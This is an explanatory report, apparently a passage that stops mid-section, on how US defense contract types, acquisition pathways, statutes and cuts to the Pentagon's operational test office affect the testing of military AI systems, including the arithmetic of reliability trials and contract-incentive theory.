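# How defense procurement structures shape the testing and assurance of military AI

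## How weapons are bought, how they are tested, and what AI changes

Defense procurement is how armed forces buy weapons, vehicles, software and services from outside suppliers. The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its costliest weapon programs, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. A growing part of the Pentagon's budget goes to artificial intelligence. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) puts the Pentagon's portfolio for autonomy and AI at $13.4 billion for fiscal year 2026, much of it for drones, maritime and underwater systems, and AI infrastructure.

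These systems need to be tested before troops depend on them. How well they are tested depends partly on technical factors and partly on the terms of the purchase, including whether the price covers tests, whether the government has a right to see the training data, and how many months the schedule leaves for trials.

### Four layers of a purchase

"Cost-plus", "OTA", "rapid fielding" and "startup" each describe a different layer of a weapons purchase. Every program has all four layers, so these labels are not alternatives to one another.

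The contract type determines who pays when the work is harder than expected. Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the supplier delivers for an agreed sum and absorbs any overrun. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the supplier's allowable costs and adds a fee, which may be fixed or depend on results. GAO notes that cost-plus contracts shift risk onto the government. The Navy chose one for the E-130J, an aircraft that relays orders to ballistic missile submarines, because integrating the mission systems looked complex and risky. In the simplest case, the supplier pays for an extra month of trials under a fixed-price contract, while the government pays under a cost-plus contract.

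The type of agreement determines which rules apply. A standard contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook. An other transaction agreement (OTA) falls outside the FAR, and the government and the contractor negotiate its terms. An OTA can set a fixed price or reimburse costs, so who pays for an overrun depends on the terms of the particular agreement.

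An acquisition pathway is the set of reviews, documents and deadlines a program must get through. The Pentagon has had six pathways since 2020, four of which matter for weapons. Major capability acquisition is the traditional route for large, long programs. The middle tier of acquisition is for prototyping or fielding within five years, the software pathway is for software released in short, repeated cycles, and urgent capability acquisition is for needs that cannot wait. A program can combine pathways or move between them.

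The last factor is the supplier's finance, meaning whose money is at risk before the government commits to buy. A venture-backed company builds a product with investors' money in the hope of selling it later. Established contractors sometimes risk their own money too. In June 2026 the Air Force gave its first production contracts for drone wingmen, uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters, to Anduril, which grew on venture capital, and General Atomics. Northrop Grumman had paid for its own entry and lost, as Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026) reported.

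These layers combine freely. The Army is developing a short-range interceptor to replace the Stinger missile, in a program called M-SHORAD Increment 3. It repays costs and adds a fixed fee, it uses other transaction authority, it runs on the middle tier, and its suppliers are Raytheon and Lockheed Martin. Anyone who associates OTAs with startups, or cost-plus with slow traditional programs, would guess wrong about it. The program assessments by GAO contain plenty of other mixtures:

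| Program | Contract type | Legal instrument | Pathway | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-SHORAD Increment 3 (interceptor) | Cost-plus-fixed-fee | OTA | Middle tier | Raytheon, Lockheed Martin |
| Mid-Range Capability (missile battery) | Cost-plus-fixed-fee | OTA and FAR contracts | Middle tier | Lockheed Martin |
| LTAMDS (air-defense radar) | Fixed-price prototypes; mixed types for production and improvements | OTA for prototypes and improvements; FAR contract for production | Middle tier, then major capability | Raytheon |
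| E-130J (communications aircraft) | Cost-plus-incentive-fee | FAR contract | Major capability | Northrop Grumman |

This makes it hard to blame or credit any one layer for how testing went. On the interceptor, one of the two companies did not report periodic cost and software data. Both work under the same contract type, instrument and pathway, and both are large established firms, so none of the four layers, at this level of description, accounts for the gap. (The negotiated terms of the two agreements may differ, which would be a finer-grained explanation.)

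The closest thing to a controlled comparison is TITAN, a U.S. Army ground station that uses machine learning to process sensor data for targeting. The Army signed separate OTAs with Palantir and Raytheon, each with a $36 million firm-fixed-price task for a prototype. The two companies still differ in much besides finance, since Palantir is a software firm and Raytheon mostly builds radars and missiles. The Army awarded the next phase to Palantir alone, at $178.4 million for ten prototypes (Nesaw, 2024, *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype*).

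The cancellation of a test of IVAS, an Army headset, could be misread as evidence that venture-backed firms escape testing. Microsoft was developing the headset under a production OTA on the middle tier, and the Army had planned an operational assessment, a trial to inform the production decision, for April 2025. That month, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, the Army approved the transfer of the agreement to Anduril, a venture-backed firm, and canceled the assessment. The Congressional Research Service describes the transfer as a novation, meaning that one party takes another's place in a contract. But the Army also stopped production and future fielding of that version of the headset in the same month and announced a follow-on effort, so there was no longer a production decision for the assessment to inform.

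A prototype OTA can also lead to a standard production contract, and GAO recommended that the Pentagon systematically track contracts that begin this way.

### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

The United States distinguishes weapons tests by their purpose and by who runs them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) defines three types. Contractors and the government conduct developmental testing before initial production or deployment to get feedback on a design. The government conducts operational testing before full-rate production or deployment to judge whether a system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. It also conducts live-fire testing to examine how survivable and lethal a system is when configured for combat. Pentagon policy encourages integrated testing too, in which developmental and operational testers share data and plans so that later tests can build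 on earlier ones.

A company's results on its own benchmark are developmental evidence, however good they look, because the company designed the system being tested and usually chose the test conditions.

The decision to give troops a system is separate from these tests. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, evaluation and the determination to field. Testing generates data about a system's behavior under stated conditions, and evaluation judges that data against stated criteria. The determination to field is based on that judgment together with military need, cost and schedule, and is typically made by an authority outside the test organization.

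The Navy's infrared search and track pod, a sensor for the F/A-18 fighter, went through all three with different results. Independent testers concluded that the pod was neither operationally effective nor suitable, partly because it was unreliable. The program office disputed the finding on effectiveness, which it attributed to how the testers had evaluated performance, and maintained that the pod met all its key requirements. Navy testers recommended continuing to introduce the pod to the fleet despite their own findings, and it entered full-rate production in June 2025. The program told GAO that, by then, pods on deployed units had exceeded the required 40 hours between mission failures. A weapon can therefore be fielded despite a bad evaluation.

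Assurance, the broader term, means justified confidence that a system will do what its makers and buyers claim. Richard and colleagues break an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. The argument is easy to neglect. If a drone finds 98 of 100 decoy vehicles on a desert range, someone still has to explain why that result is evidence of how it will perform against real vehicles in a forest.

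### What AI changes for a tester

Most of the new difficulties come from machine learning, in which a model learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats older, rule-based AI as ordinary software, with the usual testing problems.

With a conventional aircraft, testers can fly a limited number of combinations of speed and altitude and interpolate between them, because behavior mostly changes smoothly. They can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. Machine learning has no comparable theory. A tiny change in the input can produce a very different output, and failures may be scattered between the test points. The Department of Defense guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for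 many AI components. It recommends using standard statistical designs to measure average performance and, separately, red-teaming, in which testers search for failures, to measure worst-case performance.

The contract affects AI testing most directly through data. A model's behavior comes from its training examples, so testers need to know whether those examples cover the intended mission, whether the labels are correct and whether anyone has tampered with them. To check, they need access to the data, which the contract controls. FAR contracts carry a presumption that the government will generally not pay for data, according to the guidebook, and the default clauses on "data" and "software" may cover neither the training data nor the model. The government has more room to negotiate these points in agreements outside the FAR.

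Incentives in the contract can also distort what a model learns. The guidebook's example is a hypothetical chemical weapons detector whose developer earns a reward for catching attacks. Training would then penalize missed attacks heavily, which could cause so many false alarms that soldiers could not use the device. A tester who knew only the detection rate would still think the device was excellent.

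Results also vary between runs. Field conditions never repeat exactly, and a slightly different camera angle can change a brittle model's answer. Many language models also generate text partly at random, so identical inputs can give different outputs. The problem grows with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use each output as the next input. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to recover, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time.

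An AI system's performance also changes after testing as its surroundings, inputs or internal state change, for instance because an adversary has altered its tactics. This is called drift. Testers usually look for it by comparing recent inputs with the training data, which requires recording equipment that no single mission needs. The system may lack that equipment if nobody asks the designers for it early.

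Deliberate updates are more frequent than in older weapons, since developers retrain models and replace them. An agent that keeps a memory can change with no update at all; Richard and colleagues point out that it is not the same test article from one week to the next. (Stability of this sort is among eight assumptions behind established testing that, in their analysis, agents weaken.)

### What the 2025 guidebook recommends

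The Pentagon's guidebook for government teams that plan and run developmental tests mainly recommends bringing testers in early, while developers are still choosing data and models. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to rule out some kinds of failure and so reduce the number of physical tests. Testers should check that a requirement can be tested in practice as well as in principle, with a test program the government can afford. Their results should inform the concept of employment, the plan for how troops will use the system, because a model that works in one role may be unsafe in another.

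A checklist in the Department of Defense guidebook turns this into four steps: examine the data, examine the model, test the whole system with the model inside it, and track performance after fielding. The final step includes asking whether the people and equipment from the earlier steps will still be funded when the model needs retraining. On contracts, the guidebook advises testers to estimate the delay and expense that missing information would cause. It also suggests that the government could solicit bids with different levels of data sharing, so that a program manager could weigh a supplier's openness against cheaper or faster testing.

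All of this is test guidance, which GAO notes is generally not binding, unlike policy. As of May 2026, the Pentagon's developmental test office had no formally approved policy on AI, and its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* referred readers to the guidebook instead. The guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI to future editions, although the Pentagon is already buying such systems.

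### How many trials are enough

Some simple arithmetic shows why test budgets matter so much. Suppose a system succeeds on any one trial with probability R, its reliability. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, testers need a run of successes so long that a system no better than R would complete it by luck with probability 1 − C at most. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

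n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm and testers round n up to a whole number. The formula allows no failures.

Demonstrating 95% reliability at 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures. At the same confidence, 99% reliability takes 230 trials and 99.9% takes 2,302. If one failure is allowed, demonstrating 95% reliability takes 77 trials.

A short test is also risky for the supplier. A system that is 99% reliable, well above the 95% the claim requires, still has a 36% chance of failing at least once in 45 trials.

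The Army plans to use 240 test missiles in its interceptor program while Raytheon and Lockheed Martin compete. An equal split would give each design 120. If one design succeeded in all 120 firings without being changed, the results would support a claim of about 98% reliability at 90% confidence. Firings of earlier versions would not count toward the 120, and a run with any failure would not support the claim.

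The formula holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose testers run nine scenarios five times each and record 45 successes. If a model that passes a scenario once will always pass it again, the repeats add no evidence, and the test amounts to nine trials. Nine successes support a reliability of only 77% at the same confidence. This mistake is easy to make in simulation, because repeating a scenario takes almost no effort and the total looks impressive.

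The trials must also be representative, meaning that they include the conditions of use in the right proportions. A target-recognition model that is right 99% of the time in clear air and 60% in smoke would probably pass a 45-trial test in clear air. But if a quarter of real engagements happen in smoke, it will be right only about 89% of the time in the field. The right proportions are hard to know in war, because the enemy has reason to create smoke. Proportionate sampling can also miss very rare events, on which many missions depend. For these events, the Department of Defense guidebook warns, a statistically representative dataset is insufficient and may even be counterproductive.

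A model update can reset the count of successes, because the earlier trials tested a different version. If the supplier retrains the model after trial 30 of 45, the new version has only 15 successes, enough to support 86% reliability. With conventional software, engineers can often trace which parts a change affects and retest only those. Retraining can change any part of a model's behavior, so applying old results to the new version requires a specific argument that the relevant behavior has stayed the same. Without that argument, a supplier that updates its model monthly would need 540 failure-free trials a year to maintain the 95% claim and 2,760 to maintain the 99% claim.

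No program will fly 2,760 live missions a year to test one component. Simulation is the obvious way to run more tests, and the guidebook endorses it in combination with live tests that check whether the simulation matches reality. But the most faithful simulations run the system's actual software, and the government can run that software only if it has bought the rights to it.

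## Who can require an independent test and who can waive it

Buying the rights to run a supplier's software makes a test possible but does not require one. In the United States, Congress can require a test by statute, and Pentagon officials can require one through policy, which includes directives, instructions and manuals. The Pentagon can skip a test required by statute only if the statute allows a waiver, but its officials can revise or waive their own policies. The strongest testing requirements for large weapon programs are in statute, while the best-known rules for testing AI weapons are in policy.

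### What the law requires of major programs

Congress created the operational test office in 1983. In an August 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, members of the armed services committees say Congress acted because M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York, an antiaircraft gun, had failed its tests (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

The central rule is section 4171 of title 10 of the US Code, which applies to major programs. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the plan for operational testing before the tests start. Afterward, the director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon cannot make the final decision to move beyond low-rate initial production (the small early batches that supply weapons for testing) until the Secretary of Defense and the defense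 committees of Congress have that report.

Two details of the section matter for AI. The supplier's employees generally may not help conduct these tests, and an assessment based only on simulation, modeling or program documents does not count as operational testing. A company therefore cannot satisfy the law with simulated runs alone, no matter how many it does or how accurate its simulator is.

But the law requires only a report, whatever its findings, so the Navy's infrared pod could enter full-rate production despite its bad evaluation. The director has no veto, and the office's influence depends on who reads its findings. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025), William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition in the Biden administration, said that the press picks up the office's annual report and Congress pays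 attention. He doubted that the Air Force's own test center had the clout to get problems fixed.

A separate statute requires live-fire testing. It allows a waiver only if the Secretary of Defense certifies to Congress that full testing would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

Much military AI falls outside section 4171. The section does not cover programs too small to count as "major". Military Times (2026) reported that the middle tier of acquisition is also outside the office's formal mandate, and a June 2026 GAO report raised the question of whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programs. An AI model that the Pentagon rents by subscription has no production line, so there may never be a full-rate production decision for the law to delay. The condition also applies to only one decision, so it does not require a second test if the supplier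 retrains the model a month later.

Policy fills some of these gaps. The office keeps an oversight list of programs whose testing it follows, which can include middle-tier and classified programs. Whether a smaller AI program gets independent scrutiny therefore depends largely on the office's choices and staffing.

### Two Pentagon rules for AI weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and overhauled it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Programs must show, through realistic developmental and operational testing, that these weapons work against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. They must test again after significant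 changes, including those from machine learning.

The directive adds a review by senior officials before formal development and another before fielding. Some classes of weapon are exempt, such as defenses that intercept incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, and its reviews would not ordinarily apply to software that only recommends targets to an officer, because the officer still selects the target.

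The directive remains policy rather than law, but the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing it.

In December 2024, the operational test office issued Manual 5000.101, which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Unlike the developmental testers' guidebook, it binds programs. Enforcing it requires staff to read each program's test plan and object when the plan departs from the manual, but within six months of its release Hegseth had ordered deep cuts to those staff.

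The Pentagon can revise both documents without a vote in Congress, so the 2023 and 2024 texts may no longer be current.

### The Barrier Removal Board

In January 2026 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that created a Barrier Removal Board. The board meets monthly and can waive nonstatutory requirements. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy calls for eliminating "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, certification, contracting and authorizations to operate (the security approvals software needs to run on military networks). It also calls for new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release.

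GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the board's waiver power as covering any nonstatutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. On that description, the board cannot waive section 4171, but it could waive the manual on operational testing of AI. It is less clear whether the board could waive Directive 3000.09, which is also nonstatutory but has its own waiver procedure, controlled by the deputy secretary.

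The board's place in the organization may matter as much as its powers. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Hegseth had put a "barrier removal SWAT team" with these powers in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. That office also writes the Pentagon's policy on developmental testing, as GAO explains. Under the AI strategy, the same under secretary receives monthly figures on how fast the priority AI projects are deploying. None of this proves that the board will use its power to waive sensible tests, but it creates pressure to favor speed over testing.

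Hegseth defends the board by arguing that slow testing and approvals are themselves "operational risks", because troops go without useful tools while they wait. This is a fair point about some requirements. If two offices demand the same security paperwork, waiving one set does no harm. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 legal commentary on the strategy, objects that the board turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. It also describes a departure from the Pentagon's earlier approach of assuring a system throughout its life.

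The effect of a waiver depends largely on what the requirement was for. Waiving duplicate paperwork does little more than remove a delay, but waiving a 45-trial test also leaves the commander with no evidence that the system is 95% reliable.

There seems to be no public record of the board granting a waiver. This is weak evidence that it has granted none, since a waiver of an internal rule need not be public.

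### The cuts to the operational test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test office to eliminate nonstatutory or redundant functions and reduce its civilian workforce. The order also ended contractor support within seven days. GAO's June 2026 report on the reorganization lists the number of authorized civilian posts in each division. The totals in the last row are sums of GAO's figures.

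| Division | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other accounts of the same GAO report put the number of authorized civilian posts before the cuts higher, at 126. That figure appears in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), which adds that 106 of the posts were filled, and in Military Times and the letter to Hegseth. The table may leave out posts in units that the reorganization abolished, but GAO's figures are not enough to tell. By January 2026, the office had lost about half its civilian posts if the lower starting figure is right, and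 nearly two-thirds if the higher one is.

The losses were uneven. Cyber assessment recovered to nine of its ten posts, while land warfare, which covers many of the Army's ground systems, kept only five of 19. Military Times reported that the reorganization also abolished two directorates, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Losing that directorate is awkward for AI testing, which requires specialists who can question a company's choice of training data as well as officers who know tanks or aircraft.

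The number of programs on the oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since fiscal 2021. The staff cuts do not account for all 92 removals. GAO found that some programs had finished testing, merged or been canceled, while the office decided that it no longer needed to watch others.

Although the list is shorter, each remaining staff member has more programs to cover. The table's figures give about 3.0 programs per civilian post before the cuts and 3.8 in January 2026. If the starting point is 126 posts, the ratio rises from 2.1 to 3.8. Both calculations leave out contractors, who numbered between 100 and 200 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so the real increase is probably larger.

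The office's action officers, who each follow particular programs, told GAO that they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. GAO also found that the office had lost some of the secure rooms where its staff review classified programs. Access to the office's test data was disrupted for about two months when work stopped on a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that manages the data.

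The office's deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service, which gave them roughly the standing of a two-star general. In a less visible change, the reorganization eliminated those posts and had lower-ranking action officers double as deputies, so an official who must tell a general that a test plan is inadequate now holds a lower rank.

Coverage is lowest in the middle tier. As of February 2026, the oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight. Action officers worried that the military services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire testing, but GAO did not report that a service had done so.

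GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but Military Times notes that GAO identified no fielded weapon with a problem that testers had missed. That is only slightly reassuring, because an office with fewer staff will document fewer shortfalls, so confirmed cases would be slow to appear even if the risk were real.

### The disappearance of the public reports

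On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this a proactive measure to strengthen operational security. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the Pentagon's site on August 17, though unlinked, and published its own copies.

The security argument is weak for these reports because they were unclassified and had been public for years, so any adversary who wanted them could have saved them. The argument is stronger for future reports, since a list of a new weapon's faults could help an enemy even if no single fault is secret. But Congress has already addressed that concern in section 139 of title 10, which requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no dissemination controls. POGO points to another statute, section 122a, on making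 reports to Congress available to the public, and concludes that the removal appears to violate federal law. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

Publicity is one of the few ways an office without a veto can influence a program. A critical report puts less pressure on a program when only the Pentagon and a few committees can easily find it than when journalists read it. Outsiders also lose evidence when reports are hard to find. The account of the canceled IVAS headset test, for instance, comes from the office's own reporting.

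### Whether independent testing causes delay

The Pentagon defends the cuts by arguing that the office duplicated work and slowed programs down. The military services have their own test organizations, which plan and run most operational tests, and the office checks their plans and results. The Pentagon sees the cuts as a way to return the office to the oversight role Congress intended and to place more trust in the services. Hegseth estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

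Some people who value the office accept part of this. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years, that it was "burdensome", and that some scaling back might make sense. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, opposed the cuts but acknowledged that the office performed many "unstated functions", such as outreach on new testing technologies.

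Critics mainly reply that the duplication is deliberate. The services want their own weapons to succeed, so LaPlante argued that someone outside them has to check that they tested properly. The Navy testers' support for the infrared pod is some evidence for this concern. Critics also suspect another motive. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cites sources who said that the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense project, had partly triggered the cuts. The sources are anonymous, and Hegseth's order gives only redundancy and efficiency as reasons.

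The best evidence on delay comes from GAO's December 2025 report on testing, which found that programs often cite problems discovered in tests as the reason they are late. According to GAO, testing usually reveals problems that already existed. A program starts with an optimistic business case that assumes the weapon will do well in testing. When tests expose faults, costs rise and the schedule slips, so testing appears to have caused the delay. Without the test, the fault would still be there, and the military would probably find it later, after buying more copies that need the repair.

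GAO's account of what tests reveal undercuts the claim that fewer testers will make good weapons arrive sooner. It does not refute the Pentagon's whole case, because GAO did not measure how many months the office's approvals add. Zacharias said that test plans must go through many iterations, and some of those rounds may well not be worth the time they take. To settle the question, the Pentagon would need to show how long programs waited for the office and how often the office's review found something the services had missed. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Pentagon has given Congress no analysis to justify the reorganization.

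The critics' case is also incomplete, because GAO's finding supports testing in general, while the dispute is about a second, independent layer of it. Even at full strength, the office did not keep flawed weapons out of service. The remote viewing system that crews use to guide refueling on the KC-46 tanker performed badly enough to need a substantial redesign. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites this as the kind of problem the office is supposed to prevent, but the Air Force began accepting the tankers years before the cuts.

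GAO also agrees with the Pentagon that weapons testing needs to change. The same report criticizes traditional testing as reactive and of little help in speeding up development. It recommends involving testers when a program first sets its strategy and testing in repeated cycles with feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, agreed partially with five, and rejected one. But early involvement takes more of the testers' time at the start of a program, when it may produce few visible results, and that will be harder for an office with half its former posts and fewer contractors.

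The savings are small compared with the cost of the programs. Saving $300 million a year for 20 years comes to $6 billion, or 0.25% of the $2.4 trillion that the Pentagon expects to spend on its costliest weapons. The cuts would lose money if lighter scrutiny led to late redesigns and repairs that raised that spending by more than 0.25%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the usefulness of the office's findings matters more than the savings.

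Hegseth defended a broader version of the tradeoff in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of defense acquisition that also aims to reduce test oversight. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. This makes sense when the risk is wasted money, since buying ten cheap drones that might not work can be better than waiting years for one that does. The argument is weaker for testing, because an undiscovered fault in a weapon is itself an operational risk to the troops who use it.

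### What Congress has done, and the fiscal 2027 bill

Lawmakers in both parties have objected to the cuts. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House defense appropriations subcommittee, called the decision "surprising" (Bloomberg, 2026). The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The statement accompanying that year's spending law gave the Pentagon 60 days to submit a report on the reorganization's effects, including a detailed plan for meeting independent testing requirements. The Pentagon had not submitted the report as of May 2026.

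The next chance to change the rules is the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. The House passed its version on July 22, 2026, by 216 votes to 212. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a different version, but a motion to bring it to the Senate floor failed at 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. In September, POGO (2026) expected the two chambers to negotiate from these two versions. The bill was apparently still in negotiation in mid-November, when POGO's *Congress Must Keep Right-to-Repair in the NDAA* (2026) urged congressional leaders to keep a separate provision in the joint draft.

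Both versions have provisions on testing. The House bill as it left committee, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, has a section on the deputy directors of operational test and evaluation, the posts that lost their senior rank. Draft text from the House Armed Services Committee would allow regional test hubs and set up a central repository of test assets, meaning facilities that the services could use. GAO had raised a different need, for a government repository of digital test data, so that the office would not depend on a contractor's system.

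The Senate version goes further on AI, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would require rules on testing and human oversight for AI in weapons. If that became law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive the requirement to have such rules, although it might still be able to waive details the Pentagon wrote to carry them out. The Senate version would also make a new robotics command the main authority for operational testing of autonomous systems. Specialists in one place might test these systems better than scattered teams. But if the command also helped to develop or buy the robots, it would be judging its own work, and someone outside it would still need the staff and authority to check.

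## Cost-plus contracts with large defense firms

On large development programs with uncertain designs, the US government often uses cost-plus contracts, under which it pays for trials and for the redesign that follows a failure. This should help testers, because the company has little financial reason to resist more trials, but it also gives the company less reason to get the design right the first time.

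### What an extra test costs the contractor

Before work starts, the two sides agree on a target cost T, which is what they expect the work to cost, and a target fee F. The actual cost turns out to be C. The contractor's profit is then:

- Cost-plus-fixed-fee: profit = F
- Cost-plus-incentive-fee: profit = F − s × (C − T), where s is the contractor's share of any overrun
- Firm-fixed-price: profit = P − C, where P is the agreed price

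Suppose the target cost is $100 million, the target fee is $8 million, and testing that nobody planned adds $10 million.

| Contract | Contractor's profit | Government pays | Contractor's cost per extra dollar of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | $8 million | $118 million | Nothing |
| Cost-plus-incentive-fee, 20% share | $6 million | $116 million | 20 cents |
| Firm-fixed-price, $108 million | Loss of $2 million | $108 million | $1 |

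The fixed-price loss in the example assumes that the contract already required the company to do this testing, for instance because a design failed and needed a retest. If the government asks for trials beyond the contract, it normally has to pay for the change. Incentive fees also usually have a minimum. If the minimum is $4 million, the contractor's fee in the example stops falling once the overrun reaches $20 million, and beyond that point the contract works like one with a fixed fee.

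Cost-plus contracts also limit how much the government must reimburse. A contractor that reaches the limit can stop work until the government adds funds. A program office that has spent its budget cannot order more trials, even if the company is willing to run them.

Within a single fixed-fee contract, the fee stays the same however much a company spends, contrary to the common criticism that cost-plus companies earn more by spending more. US law also bans fees set as a percentage of actual cost. But higher spending on one contract can raise the fee on the next. If negotiators expect the next batch to cost $110 million because the last one did, an 8% fee comes to $8.8 million.

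### Why a buyer might repay costs

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, explain why a buyer might accept the weaker incentive of a cost-plus contract. In their model, which is based on private construction, the buyer first decides how much to spend on plans. Detailed plans cost more but leave fewer surprises. Under a fixed price, the builder keeps every dollar it saves and so works hard to cut costs, but every gap in the plans leads to haggling over a change. Reimbursing the builder's costs weakens the incentive to save but makes changes easier to agree on. Cost-plus suits complex projects better because they would need very expensive plans and will have many changes anyway.

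Renegotiating contracts can be expensive. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, estimates that the costs of adapting highway paving contracts to surprises make up about 10% of the average winning bid. A later version of that work, quoted in *Auctions versus negotiations*, estimates that renegotiation costs between 55 cents and about $2 for every dollar of change. At those rates, adding $10 million of tests to a fixed-price contract would add another $5.5 million to $20 million in renegotiation costs. These estimates come from road contracts in California, so they are only a rough indication of what the Pentagon might pay to change a weapons contract.

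Under the model, cost-plus contracts suit testing when developers learn from each round of trials what to build and test next. Machine learning fits this condition well because a newly discovered failure may require more data, retraining and another set of trials.

But the model concerns the cost of responding to problems once they are found, and a program manager who is already late may not want to look for them. In an earlier version of the model, Bajari and Tadelis (1999) also found that cost-plus is preferable when finishing sooner is more valuable, yet many American cost-plus programs are notoriously slow. Less haggling presumably saves time on each change, but it cannot make up for a design that needs hundreds of changes.

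### Why a schedule bonus can harm quality

The government could try to fix the weak incentive with bonuses, such as one for on-time delivery. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show how this can go wrong. They ask why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive.

In their model, the builder divides effort between t₁, which the owner cannot measure (such as attention to detail), and t₂, which affects a measured result x (such as the finish date). The builder's pay is

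S = αx + β

where β is a flat sum and α is the strength of the bonus. The builder will do a certain amount of work for flat pay and does not mind how the owner wants it divided. The job is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention at all. Under these assumptions the best α is exactly zero, even if the builder is indifferent to financial risk. Any positive bonus makes an hour spent on t₂ more rewarding than an hour spent on t₁, so the builder moves every hour to t₂.

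Suppose the builder works 100 hours, and the value of the job is the hours spent on quality multiplied by the hours spent on speed. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. A speed bonus might lead the builder to work 20 more hours, but with all 120 hours spent on speed, the value falls to 0 × 120 = 0.

In a weapons program, delivery dates are easy to measure. It is much harder to measure how well a system will cope with unfamiliar conditions, or how thoroughly the contractor checked that new software had not broken old functions (regression testing). Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that a strong delivery bonus will produce punctual, poorly tested weapons. This is a second justification for cost-plus contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by Laffont and Tirole in which concern for quality helps to explain such contracts.

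Commercial builders often get completion bonuses, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to commercial buyers being able to specify and check quality more easily than homeowners can. By the same logic, a schedule bonus is safer with independent testing and riskier after cuts to the operational test office. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that easily measured tasks should go to one worker and the rest to another, with strong rewards only for the first. A program could apply this by paying one team for deliveries and giving a separate team flat pay to look for faults.

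The zero-bonus result is fragile, though, because it depends on a contractor who will accept flat pay and still divide its time as asked. A large defense firm also needs its best engineers for other contracts, and a fixed fee gives it no financial reason to keep them on this one.

### What the F-35 bonuses bought

The F-35, a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies, is the Pentagon's most expensive weapon. Lockheed Martin has developed the jet and its upgrades mostly under cost-reimbursement contracts, but it builds production aircraft under fixed-price-incentive contracts, in which the government and the company share cost overruns up to a price ceiling. Both types of contract can include separate performance fees.

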